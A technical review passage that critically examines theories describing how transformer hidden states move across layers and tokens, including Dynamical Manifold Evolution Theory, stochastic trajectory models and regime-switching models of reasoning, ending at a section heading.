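The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its hidden states to the observer's beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The model had seen only symbols, never the triangle or the internal states of the process that generated them, so it learned the geometry because the geometry helped with prediction. The map uses only a few directions in the hidden states, so the result doesn't describe their full shape. Still, the correct shape of the beliefs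 was known in advance, the model learned it, and it is not a smooth manifold. Movement through this shape still follows a fixed rule, because the current belief and the next symbol exactly determine the next belief.

A fractal could also pass the volume-growth test. In the Sierpinski triangle, a fractal made of three half-size copies of itself, the number of points within a given radius roughly triples each time the radius doubles. The average slope is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.58, at every scale. Because the slope has no lasting change, the test would not reject a manifold. Only the fractional value would show that the shape is a fractal, and the estimates for language models are far too imprecise to distinguish a dimension of 14 from one of 14.4.

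Nobody can write down the true source of ordinary text, so the set of ideal beliefs is unknown and may be far more complicated than a triangle. Testing layers separately can also miss the geometry. In another source that Shai and colleagues used, different beliefs could lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, and the geometry appeared only when they combined the vectors from several layers.

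## How does Dynamical Manifold Evolution Theory model generation, and does its evidence support it?

Dynamical Manifold Evolution Theory (DMET) assumes both a smooth surface and a law of motion, whereas the fractal of beliefs had only a law of motion. Zhang and Dong submitted the first version of the theory in May 2025, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on more models in the 2026 version. The two versions sometimes report opposite results, so it matters which one a number comes from.

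### Three assumptions and one equation

Zhang and Dong start from the three assumptions introduced earlier: the hidden state *h* always lies on a low-dimensional manifold, it moves smoothly over that manifold as the model writes, and it converges into one of several basins of attraction. They describe the motion with a differential equation:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\nabla V(h) + g(h, u)$$

Here *V* is a potential, and −∇*V* points in the direction where *V* falls fastest. The term *g* is a push that depends on the state and the context *u*. For example, suppose the state is a single number and *V* = *h*²/2. The gradient term is then −*h*, which pulls the state towards 0. If the context adds a constant push of 3, the state settles at 3 instead, where the two terms cancel. In DMET, the potential represents the model's general knowledge of language, and the context shifts the point where the state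 settles.

Zhang and Dong match each term to a part of the transformer. The feed-forward network supplies −∇*V*, attention supplies *g*, and layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each update, controls the size of the time step. Each layer is then one step of Euler's method.

Dynamical Manifold Evolution Theory also describes the residual connection, which adds each layer's update to the hidden state, as inertia. But a moving body with inertia keeps moving when no force acts on it, whereas a hidden state stays the same when a layer's update is zero. The theory derives the residual formula by assuming heavy damping, which makes inertia negligible.

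### Time means two different things

In the equation, *t* counts layers, but the metrics follow final-layer states from token to token. The tests therefore measure a different trajectory from the one the equation describes.

The path across layers can be smooth even when the path across tokens is not. For example, the equation d*h*/d*t* = *h* − *h*³ describes a potential with two valleys, at 1 and −1. A state that starts above 0 moves to 1, and a state that starts below 0 moves to −1. Suppose four successive tokens start at 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3. Each state moves smoothly into a valley across the layers, as DMET requires, but the final states are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so they jump between valleys with every new token. Conversely, final states could stay close together from token to token even if the layers moved each one erratically.

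*The Geometry of Semantic Space* (Liang, 2026) separates token position from layer depth, treating position as a coordinate along the text and depth as time. DMET would need a similar separation and an argument connecting motion across layers to motion across tokens. That argument would have to account for sampling, because a final-layer state affects later states only through the token sampled from it.

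### When does a force have a potential?

Most of the theory, including its valleys and attractors, depends on the claim that the feed-forward network acts as −∇*V*. Zhang and Dong support this claim with the universal approximation theorem, under which a wide enough network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous vector field on a bounded region. These fields include ones with no potential as well as gradient fields, so the theorem doesn't establish which kind a trained network resembles. Zhang and Dong add that a training penalty on rotation would push the network towards a gradient field, but ordinary language-model training has no such penalty.

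The field (−*y*, *x*) is a simple example of a force without a potential. It points up at (1, 0) and left at (0, 1). A state that follows it circles the origin anticlockwise forever. If the state were descending a potential, *V* would fall all the way around. After one lap, *V* would be lower than at the start, even though the state is back at the same point.

The Jacobian of a vector field is the table of how strongly each output component responds to each input component. A differentiable field has a potential if and only if its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere. This means a small change in coordinate *i* must affect the force along *j* exactly as much as the same change in *j* affects the force along *i*. The rotation field fails this test because one of these effects is 1 and the other is −1. *Gradient Networks* (2024) uses the test to design networks that have a potential.

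Each neuron in a feed-forward network reads the state along one direction and writes along another. A neuron that reads *y* and writes to *x* makes *x* respond to *y*, but not *y* to *x*. The usual way to restore symmetry is to tie the weights, so that every neuron writes along the direction it reads. *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders* (2015) gives this as a sufficient condition, along with some more general ones. *On approximating ∇f with neural networks* (2019) finds the same tied pattern in networks with one hidden layer, and proves that all the input weights in the deeper networks it studies would have to be parallel for symmetry. A transformer learns its reading and writing weights separately, which is useful because a neuron that detects a mention of a river can add information about water instead of more of the same signal.

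### What a Hodge decomposition can and can't supply

The 2026 version appeals to a Hodge decomposition, which splits a vector field into a gradient part and a remainder that has no potential. This split exists under fairly mild conditions, but the gradient part can be small or zero. For example, on a disc centred at the origin, with the usual boundary condition, the gradient part of (−*y*, *x*) is zero.

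Even a substantial gradient part need not govern the motion. Consider the field

$$F(x,y) = (-x,\,-4y) + 5\,(-y,\,x)$$

The first part is −∇*V* for *V* = (*x*² + 4*y*²)/2, and the second is a rotation. At the point (2, ½), the state moves in the direction (−4.5, 8), and *V* rises at a rate of 7. The state eventually spirals in to the origin, even though the potential that is supposed to guide it increases at points along the way. So even with a decomposition, we'd still need to know how large the remainder is and whether it makes *V* increase.

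The form of DMET's equation doesn't restrict the motion either, because any update *F* satisfies it for any potential *V* if we set *g* = *F* + ∇*V*. The equation restricts the motion only if *V* or *g* is limited. Zhang and Dong argue that attention can approximate any function *g* that satisfies a mild smoothness condition, which leaves the context term *g* almost entirely free. The limit therefore has to come from the feed-forward network.

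Zhang and Dong bound the distance between the continuous path and the transformer's states by a sum of three terms. One term is proportional to the error in treating the feed-forward network as a gradient, which they do not measure for any trained model either. If that error is large, the bound allows the two paths to be far apart.

### How symmetric are trained layers?

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at 1,000 hidden states from Wikipedia text, then averaged them for each layer. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians came in complex pairs, each of which describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. An average of symmetric matrices is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues, so the individual Jacobians can't all have been symmetric.

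The 98% is less striking than it sounds. A 2×2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0.001 and −0.001 off it has a complex pair of eigenvalues but rotates vectors very little. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only about 51 real eigenvalues, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

Another of their measures, which is more informative, compares the 64 input directions that matter most to a layer with the 64 directions in which its largest outputs point. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from about 0.04 near the bottom of the stack to about 0.70 near the top, so the upper layers look fairly symmetric. But much of each layer's output is its input passed through unchanged, and that part is perfectly symmetric. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed that part, leaving only the update that DMET describes with *V* and *g*, the overlap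 stayed below about 0.20 in every layer.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives a more direct measurement. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and only the symmetric part can come from a potential. The antisymmetric share of a layer's linear response was between 0.675 and 0.687, compared with 0 for a gradient field and about 0.706 for a random matrix. By this measure, trained layers are only slightly closer to having a potential than a random matrix is.

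Both studies measured whole layers, including attention. Fernando and Guitchounts restricted attention to one token, which removes the influence of other tokens but leaves attention's linear map in the result. Some of the asymmetry could therefore come from attention, where DMET allows it. Measuring the feed-forward network alone in the same way would be a fairer test. A gradient description may also work better for averages than for individual states, since Quemy's fitted potentials recovered more than half of the motion of states averaged over many contexts.

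Liang classes the feed-forward network as non-conservative, meaning it has no potential, which is the opposite of DMET's mapping. This is weak evidence about trained models, because Liang's framework largely translates transformer components into geometric terms. But two theories built from the same mathematics assign the same component opposite roles, so we evidently can't tell from the architecture alone which role is right.

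### The stability theorem

To show that the path converges, Zhang and Dong give a condition under which a resting point *h*\* is asymptotically stable, meaning that nearby states approach it and stay there. In its simplest form, the condition is

$$(h - h^*)\cdot g(h,u) \;\le\; (h - h^*)\cdot \nabla V(h)$$

for every state other than *h*\*. If we move everything to one side and substitute the equation of motion, this becomes (*h* − *h*\*) · d*h*/d*t* ≤ 0. So the condition is that the state never moves away from *h*\*. This nearly assumes the conclusion, and one would have to check it in a model before learning anything about text.

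The condition also isn't quite enough. Let *V* be zero everywhere and let *g* be the rotation field. Both sides are then zero everywhere, so the condition holds, but the state circles the origin without getting closer to it. The proof works only if the inequality is strict.

A strict version of the condition would instead conflict with DMET's assumption that there are several attractors, because every state on the manifold would move towards *h*\*, making it the only one. Applying the condition to one basin at a time would fix this, but it requires finding the basins.

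In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues describe *V* and the manifold as phenomenological, meaning that they summarise how the model behaves and are not objects anyone has located inside it. A phenomenological theory can still make accurate predictions. Fourier's equation for heat flow did so without an account of molecules, because it had a definite form and a conductivity that one could measure in one experiment and use in another. The equivalent for DMET would be a formula for *V* with a few adjustable numbers, fitted to some texts and then used to predict the motion in others, but DMET's metrics do not involve *V*.

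### Three measures of a path

Zhang and Dong call the first metric state continuity. It is the average distance between successive states:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert$$

Despite its name, *C* is larger for paths with longer jumps.

The second metric, *Q*, is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated a set of clusters is. The *k*-means algorithm first sorts the states into *k* clusters. For each state, *a* is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The state's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), and *Q* is the average score over all states. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

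The third metric, *P*, is total persistence. If we connect every pair of states closer than some distance and slowly increase that distance, separate pieces merge, and loops appear and later fill in. Each piece or loop has a lifetime, the range of distances over which it exists, and *P* is the sum of these lifetimes.

For example, suppose a path visits the states 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a number line, in that order. Its steps are 1, 9 and 1, so *C* = 11/3, or about 3.67. With the clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11}, the state at 0 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 10.5, so its score is 0.905. The state at 1 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 9.5, so its score is 0.895. By symmetry, the other two states have the same pair of scores, so *Q* is 0.90. For *P*, the four points start as separate pieces. Both close pairs join at a distance of 1, and the two resulting pieces join at a distance of 9. The lifetimes are therefore 1, 1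 and 9, which total 11.

| Path | *C* | *Q* | *P* (pieces only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10, 11 | 3.67 | 0.90 | 11 |
| 0, 10, 1, 11 | 9.67 | 0.90 | 11 |
| 0, 10, 100, 110 | 36.67 | 0.90 | 110 |

In the second row, the path alternates between the clusters. *C* nearly triples, but *Q* and *P* do not change, because neither depends on the order of the states.

The third row multiplies every coordinate by 10, and both *C* and *P* grow tenfold. The zero-dimensional part of *P*, which counts separate pieces, always equals the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points. Here the tree consists of the links 0–1, 1–10 and 10–11. Longer vectors or more widely scattered states therefore raise *P* even if the shape doesn't change. The two metrics are also not independent. If both use the same vectors, the zero-dimensional part of *P* can't exceed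 the total length of the path, *T* times *C*, because the path itself is a network that connects all the points.

Loops depend on scale in the same way. Four points at the corners of a unit square form a loop when the distance reaches 1, and the loop fills in at √2, the length of the diagonal. So its lifetime is 0.41, or 4.1 if the square's sides are ten times longer. In the appendix to the 2025 version, Zhang and Dong count only loops.

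*Q* can be high even when the data have no clusters, because *k*-means always returns some. For example, if points lie evenly along a line and *k*-means cuts the line in the middle, *Q* is about 0.63. Zhang and Dong also choose the number of clusters that gives the best score, which can only raise the result.

### From geometry to good text

Zhang and Dong predict that continuity makes text fluent, that well-separated clusters make it grammatical, and that persistence makes it coherent. They argue that if two successive hidden states are close, the model's next-token probabilities at those two positions will also be similar, and the text will be fluent.

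In fluent text, though, the writer's expectations have to change sharply from one word to the next. After "the", English allows nouns and adjectives but hardly ever a verb, while after "the cat" a verb is very likely. Expectations stay most nearly constant in text that has got stuck, such as "very very very very". A scoring model that has picked up the pattern also gives such text a low perplexity, so even a reliable link between short steps and low perplexity would not show that smooth paths produce good writing.

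The argument is also inconsistent. Zhang and Dong define *C* as the length of a step and state that a large *C* makes successive predictions similar, but their proof sketch relies on small steps to make them similar.

### The first experiment

For the 2025 version, Zhang and Dong used one model, DeepSeek-R1, and one prompt, "The future of AI is". They varied two settings that control how the program picks tokens. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens. Top-*p* sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. They combined ten temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 with four values of *p*, and generated ten 100-token continuations for each of the 40 combinations, for a total of 400 texts.

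After reducing the states to two or three dimensions, they found two clusters, one large and one small, with a *Q* of 0.76. That is above the 0.63 for an evenly filled line, but not by enough to establish the clusters on its own. They also saw the 400 paths start close together and fan out, and took this as evidence against a random walk. But every text began with the same prompt, so the paths would start close together and then drift apart under almost any process.

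The paper describes three phases in single texts: a local search over the first ten tokens, an expansion from about token 30 to 60, and a convergence from about token 70 to 100. It interprets the convergence as the natural closing of the content. But the texts stopped at 100 tokens because that was the limit, whether or not the content was complete. A random walk traces half a cosine wave along its first principal component, so it also starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and slows down at the end.

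The main evidence is a set of regressions that estimate how a text's quality changes with *C*, *Q* and *P*, controlling for temperature and top-*p*. Zhang and Dong measured each text's perplexity with the language model GPT-2 XL. In the regression on the logarithm of perplexity, the coefficient of *C* was −0.031, so texts with longer steps had lower perplexity. Zhang and Dong interpret this as showing that smoother trajectories reduce perplexity, but with *C* as they define it, the result is the reverse. Their interpretation would be right if the regression used a reversed score, but they don't mention one.

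The effect would be small in either direction. The paper scales every state to length 1 before computing *C*, so no step can be longer than 2. If the coefficient uses those units, going from no movement to the longest possible steps would change perplexity by about 6%.

*Q* had a coefficient of 0.081 on grammatical accuracy, with a p-value below 0.05. The table has 15 coefficients, so we would expect 0.75 false positives at that threshold if none of the metrics had any effect. The evidence for an association between *P* and coherence was stronger, with a coefficient of 0.009 and a p-value below 0.001. But Zhang and Dong also say that longer texts become topologically more complex and use this to explain why long texts drift off their subject, so they treat more topological structure as a sign of both coherence and incoherence.

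Finally, the regressions have 120 observations, although there were 400 texts. If each observation is one text, 280 are missing.

### The 2026 experiment

Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with six models, 40 decoding settings and 1,080 runs. Using more models makes the test much better, because a pattern found in one model with one prompt could easily be peculiar to either.

The coefficient of *C* on log-perplexity changed from −0.031 to +0.015. Texts with longer steps now had higher perplexity, as the proof sketch would lead us to expect. Each version presents its result as confirming the theory. But if either sign can confirm it, this regression doesn't test it. Different models or units could change the coefficient's size, but a change of units can't reverse its sign, because multiplying a variable by a positive number preserves the sign.

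An appendix to the 2026 version gives yet another value, −0.959. The signs may be opposite because the appendix and the main analysis control for different things. For instance, longer steps might go with higher perplexity within each model, while the models with the longest steps write the most predictable text. A regression that ignores the differences between models could then give a negative coefficient, while one that allows for them gives a positive one. The results need an explanation of this kind, because without it a reader can't tell which sign the theory predicts.

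In a useful control in the same appendix, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the states in each run and recomputed *C*, which then measures only how widely the states are scattered. If smooth motion were responsible for the association, the coefficient should fall to about zero. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect vanishes, but the coefficient in their table is −0.553. Taken at face value, 58% of the association remains after shuffling. Shuffled steps are longer, so the two coefficients are exactly comparable only if both versions of *C* have the same scale. On these numbers, the spread of the states accounts for most of the result, and their order accounts for at most the rest.

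*C* also adds little to what the other variables predict. *R*², the share of variance explained, was 0.548 with *C* in the regression and 0.510 without it. With more than a thousand runs, a difference of 0.038 may well be real, so *C* could still contain some information about a text. That is a much weaker conclusion than the 2025 version's claim that the trajectory's properties directly determine the text's quality.

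Persistence (*P*) does not significantly predict coherence in the 2026 regressions, although this link was the best supported of the three predictions in 2025. The failure isn't surprising, because *P* grows whenever the states spread out.

The evidence for a low-dimensional manifold is also hard to interpret. The 2026 version adds principal components until they explain 85% of the variance. Any data set reaches 85% with enough components, so reaching it isn't evidence for the theory. Reaching it with few components, compared with data that have no manifold, could be. Zhang and colleagues also report that the leading components explain 81.3% of the variance. As a rough comparison, the first three components of a long random walk explain about 83%.

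The run counts are also inconsistent. The 2026 regressions list 1,200 observations for 1,080 runs. If every model ran at every setting, there were 240 combinations, so 1,200 would mean five runs of each and 1,080 would mean four and a half. A separate breakdown of runs by number of clusters adds up to 1,020. Dropped or repeated runs might explain these discrepancies, which don't prove that the coefficients are wrong. But the effects are small enough for the choice of runs to matter.

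### The adaptive decoder

A theory of trajectories would be more convincing if people could use it to improve a model's text. In the 2025 version, Zhang and Dong acknowledge that they have found only correlations and that establishing causes would require intervening on the trajectories. Their practical advice in that version was about settings, such as using a temperature of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 to balance creativity and coherence, or starting a text at a higher temperature and lowering it later.

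The 2026 version adds an adaptive decoder, which changes how the model samples tokens as it generates text. In the main comparison, the decoder reduced perplexity from 48.46 to 14.64. But it works by lowering the temperature, which reduces perplexity whether or not the states lie on a manifold.

We can check this with a model that chooses between two tokens with scores of 2 and 0. The first token has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at a temperature of 0.5. If the model scores both sets of text at temperature 1, the average perplexity falls from 1.44 to 1.18 simply because it picks the unlikely token less often at the lower temperature.

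One could test whether the geometry contributes anything by comparing the adaptive decoder with an ordinary one set to the same average temperature. A stricter test would apply the same sequence of temperatures at random moments, so that only the timing differs. If reacting to the trajectory helps, the adaptive decoder should beat both. The comparison should include a measure such as human judgements of quality, because minimising perplexity alone rewards dull and repetitive text.

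The large improvement may not be repeatable. Perplexity changed by −33.8 in the main comparison, but by only −1.90 ± 3.66 in five further runs. If 3.66 is the standard deviation across the five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is about −6.4 to +2.6. If it is the standard error, the interval is more than twice as wide. Either way, the further runs are compatible with the decoder having no effect.

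## Can a simple random process reproduce the trajectories?

DMET assumes forces that its tests never measure. Two studies instead recorded many trajectories and looked for a simple equation that produces similar ones. Both used equations with a random term, one for trajectories across layers and the other for trajectories across tokens.

### Drift and diffusion

A stochastic differential equation describes a quantity whose changes are partly predictable and partly random. The simplest one is

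$$dX = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The drift *v* is the predictable rate of change, and the diffusion *σ* sets the strength of the noise. The random part *W* has a mean of zero and a variance equal to the elapsed time. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) uses this equation to model how people accumulate evidence before making a choice.

Suppose *X* starts at 0, with *v* = 2 and *σ* = 3. After one unit of time, *X* has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, so the noise hides the drift. After 100 units, the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is only 30, because drift grows in proportion to time and noise grows in proportion to the square root of time.

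The drift can also depend on the state. If it is −*X*/2 and *σ* = 1, the drift pulls the state towards 0 while the noise keeps pushing it away. The two effects eventually balance, and *X* fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The equation predicts this spread but not where any one path will be at a given moment.

### An ensemble of trajectories across layers

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens. They typically ran 3,000 to 14,000 of these through GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. They recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer, which gave each layer a cloud of points, one per chunk. The chunks' trajectories through the layers followed a common path with some individual variation.

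A transformer's layers involve no randomness, so the noise in the equation stands for everything the equation leaves out, including the earlier tokens in the chunk.

They found the main directions of each cloud using singular value decomposition, which is like PCA without first subtracting the mean. To test how many directions the model needs, they kept only the first *K* after each layer and let the model continue to its next-token probabilities. They compared these with the original probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With 256 directions, the divergence was about 10% of its value for unrelated texts.

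This test is more useful than measuring variance because it checks whether the model still makes similar predictions. The result is compatible with the much lower estimates from neighbour distances, since a curved 20-dimensional surface can extend in 256 straight directions.

The 256 directions turn slightly from layer to layer, and the total turn over the whole stack is so large that no fixed set of 256 would work for every layer. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the trajectories follow a "low-dimensional, non-Euclidean manifold". They mean that the flat 256-dimensional space at each layer is tilted relative to the one before, so that together these spaces form a curved shape.

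In geometry, "non-Euclidean" usually has a stricter meaning. On a sphere, the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. A rolled-up sheet of paper is curved in space, but the angles of a triangle drawn on it still add up to 180 degrees. The turning directions are evidence of bending like the rolled sheet's. They do not establish that distances within the surface differ from those in flat geometry, or that the points at any one layer form a smooth surface.

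### Rotation, stretching and noise

To predict a state *τ* layers ahead, Sarfati and colleagues treat the cloud as an elastic solid that turns and stretches:

$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top}x(t) + w(t,\tau)$$

Here *R*(*t*)<sup>⊤</sup> gives the state's coordinates along the cloud's axes at layer *t*. The matrix Λ multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the cloud's later size to its earlier size along that axis, and *R*(*t*+*τ*) places the result on the later axes. If a state has a coordinate of 4 along an axis where the cloud grows from 2 to 3, its predicted coordinate is 6. The remaining error is *w*.

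Across pairs of layers, the errors closely followed a bell curve with a mean of zero. Their variance grew in proportion to *e*<sup>0.18(*t*+*τ*)</sup>, or about 20% per layer. To obtain a differential equation, the researchers interpolated the rotations and stretches between layers, though they noted that the interpolated positions have no meaning in themselves. Clouds simulated from layer 12 to layer 16 looked much like the real ones in plots of the four leading directions. A linear classifier trained to tell predicted states from real ones was right only 46% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

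The paper describes this as a model with few parameters. The noise needs only two, but specifying a full set of axes in 1,024 dimensions takes 523,776 numbers for each layer. Including the sizes along each axis, the total for 24 layers is about 12.6 million. That is far fewer than the language model's 355 million parameters, but too many for a simple law of motion.

### Why the clouds had to match

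The prediction for a later layer uses the axes and sizes of the real cloud at that layer, so it is not a forecast in the usual sense. Much of the agreement follows from the formula.

The singular value decomposition writes the table of states at layer *t* as *U*Σ*V*<sup>⊤</sup>. *U* contains the cloud's axes, Σ its sizes along them, and *V* the position of each text within the cloud. The formula replaces *U* and Σ with their values at the later layer but keeps the old *V*. The predicted cloud therefore has exactly the right axes and sizes regardless of where the individual texts have moved, which leaves little for a linear classifier to detect.

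For example, suppose two texts have states at −1 and 1, and a layer swaps them. The cloud stays the same, so the formula predicts no movement. It reproduces the cloud perfectly but is wrong by 2 for each text. A better test would measure the axes and sizes on some texts, predict the states of others, and report how much of the variation between texts the prediction explains.

A related problem is that the noise term makes the predicted cloud too wide, because the prediction already has the full spread of the real cloud before independent noise is added. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 1 at two successive layers and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The formula predicts no change, and its errors have a variance of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. Adding independent noise of that size gives a total variance of 1.4 instead of 1. An ordinary regression avoids this by predicting 0.8 times the old value.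 That prediction has a variance of 0.64, and adding noise with a variance of 0.36 brings the total to 1. The formula's extra variance would be hard to see in plots of the leading directions, where the cloud is widest.

The variance of the errors also depends only on the layer being predicted. Under the fitted formula, predicting layer 20 from layer 19 is as uncertain as predicting it from layer 5, but in a diffusion the error starts at zero and builds up with time. To get a differential equation, Sarfati and colleagues keep only the growth of the variance from layer to layer. If we ignore the stretching, their equation adds about one-sixth as much noise over one layer as their fitted formula gives for a one-layer prediction.

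The formula probably captures something about each text, because its errors were uncorrelated and about equal in all directions. If it captured nothing, the errors would resemble differences between unrelated draws from the same elongated cloud, which are largest along the cloud's long axes. The errors also didn't depend on the gap, but we would expect that even if the formula contained no information about individual texts, since the difference between two unrelated draws depends only on the cloud. Comparing the variance of the errors with the variance of the cloud at the same layer would show how much the formula captures.

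Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text may lie in how its trajectory deviates from the common path. If so, their equation describes the part of the motion that all texts share and treats the meaning as noise.

### Untrained models and random tokens

When Sarfati and colleagues gave GPT-2 random sequences of tokens, the trajectories followed a path similar to that of ordinary text, so the common path doesn't depend on the input making sense. A linear classifier could still separate random from ordinary text at every layer. They interpret this as two adjacent manifolds, but the two groups could also be parts of one manifold, just as a straight line can separate the left and right halves of a single sheet. The groups also differ in their final tokens, because a random draw from the vocabulary picks many rare tokens. Shuffling the words of *Walden* would have been a closer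 comparison.

Training made a large difference. Sarfati and colleagues found that in a GPT-2 with random weights, the trajectories were nearly straight and parallel, and the errors were far from a bell curve and did not follow the same growth rule. When they reset only layers 13 to 24, the trajectories followed the usual path up to layer 12 and then scattered around that point. The model therefore learns the common path, even though the path isn't specific to meaningful text.

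The equation also described most layers of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models. For Llama 2, the variance of the errors grew faster, by about 31% per layer. In Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models, the last layer had much larger errors than expected. Sarfati and colleagues suspect fine-tuning is the cause, but the errors might occur without it. In Pythia-410M, which had no such fine-tuning, the first and last layers also turn the hidden state much more than the layers between them. A later conference abstract, *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, describes distinct learning stages in the trajectories of various models but gives no measurements.

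### Switching between regimes from sentence to sentence

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, by Carson and Reisizadeh, records a model's final-layer state at the end of each sentence as the model writes out its reasoning. The data come from eight models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, and eight benchmarks, including school maths (GSM-8K), common-sense questions and yes-or-no questions. The data contain about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 steps, or only about four steps per trajectory, so most texts give little information about long-run behaviour.

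Carson and Reisizadeh first removed every step no longer than 10 in their normalised units to filter out minor variation. This also removed the sentences after which the state hardly moved, which a theory of attractors would need to include. Such a filter can create apparent groups. For example, if steps along a line follow a single bell curve centred on zero, deleting the short ones leaves two separate clusters. The effect should be much weaker in many dimensions, but repeating the analysis without the filter would be a simple way to check for it.

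They then fitted a single linear map from each state to the next, which gave an *R*² of about 0.51. They turned to a model with regimes because the errors seemed to fall into several groups.

In a regime-switching model, a hidden variable determines which drift and diffusion apply, as *Broadly Applicable Approximate MCMC for Switching Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) sets out. A commuter's position, for instance, changes in one way on foot and in another on a train, and one could infer the mode of travel from the positions alone. When the drift is linear, this is equivalent to a standard model in neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour, according to *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026). The version for language models is

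$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\left(M_{Z}V^{\top}h_t + b_{Z}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

where *Z* is the current regime and *V* contains 40 directions. Each regime has its own linear map *M*, constant push *b* and amount of noise *ε*. A table of probabilities gives the chance of moving from each regime to each other one.

Four regimes scored best on statistical criteria that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that these might be breaking a problem down, putting an answer together, exploring, and getting stuck in a failure loop. But several bell curves can score better than one even when there is only one process, if its errors are skewed or have heavy tails. If the fit pooled all eight models, some regimes might also correspond to different models instead of different phases of reasoning.

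### What happens to the other half of the variance?

Carson and Reisizadeh's approximation requires the directions outside their 40 to have little influence on the drift, though they don't claim that the process is confined to the 40. They measure this influence with a quantity called leakage, which they assume is far below 1. Their calculation doesn't establish that it is small, because the upper limit they derive for it includes the relative size of the drift outside the 40 directions, which they put at 0.50. If half the variance lies outside, the ratio of lengths is √0.5, or about 0.71, so even that figure may be too low.

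A direction with little variance can still affect the model's predictions. On a yes-or-no question, the states for the two answers might differ by a small amount in one direction, while topic and style vary widely in others. One test is to keep only 40 directions of the states and check whether the model still predicts the same tokens. GPT-2 medium needed about 256 directions to come close to its original predictions.

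### How much do the regimes improve prediction?

Carson and Reisizadeh compared the full model with simpler versions on data that they had not used for fitting:

| Model | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 directions | 0.74 |
| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| Four regimes, all directions | 0.60 |
| Four regimes, constant push only | 0.35 |
| One linear map, all directions | 0.51 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the full model's *R*² is 0.68 instead of 0.74. Regimes improve the prediction with either figure, but it's unclear how much of the explained variance reflects a law of motion.

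The comparison lacks the simplest baseline, predicting that the state won't change. By the earlier formula for the average step, this prediction has an *R*² of 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the correlation between successive states. The best linear prediction has an *R*² of *r*² if the correlation is the same in every direction. An *R*² of 0.51 then corresponds to *r* ≈ 0.71, for which predicting no change would give an *R*² of about 0.43.

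The switching equation also predicts no change outside its 40 directions, because only *h*<sub>*t*</sub> contributes there. Those directions omit half of the variance. If *R*² covers the whole state, any accuracy on that half comes only from carrying the current values forward, whereas if *R*² covers only the 40 directions, it excludes that half.

The predictions may also have used information about the states they were meant to predict. To predict the next state, the model needs the probability of each regime at the present step. The main text defines these probabilities using only past and present states, but the fitting procedure in the appendix uses the whole trajectory, including the state to be predicted. If a coin toss decided whether the next state was 1 or −1, no prediction made before the toss could beat chance, but a model that inferred the "regime" from the outcome would score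 perfectly. The reported predictions may have used the main text's definition, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

Fitted models transferred better between tasks than between language models. A model fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM-8K had an *R*² of 0.73 on that task and 0.65 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps. When the same fitted model was applied to Mistral-7B, its *R*² was 0.48 on GSM-8K and 0.37 on StrategyQA. The comparison between language models is hard to interpret because hidden states have 8,192 numbers in Llama-2-70B and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, and the paper doesn't explain how their directions were matched.

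### Predicting when a model accepts a falsehood

A separate experiment makes the regimes easier to interpret. Carson and Reisizadeh had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT reason about twelve misinformation themes for about 50 sentences per run. In some runs, they inserted misleading prompts at fixed points. After each sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and computed a belief score from the probabilities of "True" and "False". Most scores were near 0 or 1.

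The fitted model had three regimes, for rejecting the claim, being uncertain and accepting it. Its accuracy in predicting whether the language model would end up accepting the claim was 88% for Llama and 85% for Gemma. In the paper's table, a small recurrent neural network reached 68% and 65%, and a linear model 55% and 52%. The paper's text gives higher figures for these baselines, between 62% and 78%, so it is unclear how much more accurate the fitted model was.

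The belief score comes from the model's answers, not from the fitted regimes, so this is better evidence than naming clusters after the fact. But the misleading prompts could explain much of the success. If most misled runs ended in acceptance and most others in rejection, knowing which runs contained such prompts would be enough to predict the outcome well. The simulations also received pushes estimated from real misled runs, so a sudden shift after each push is not surprising.

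### A test with shuffled sentences

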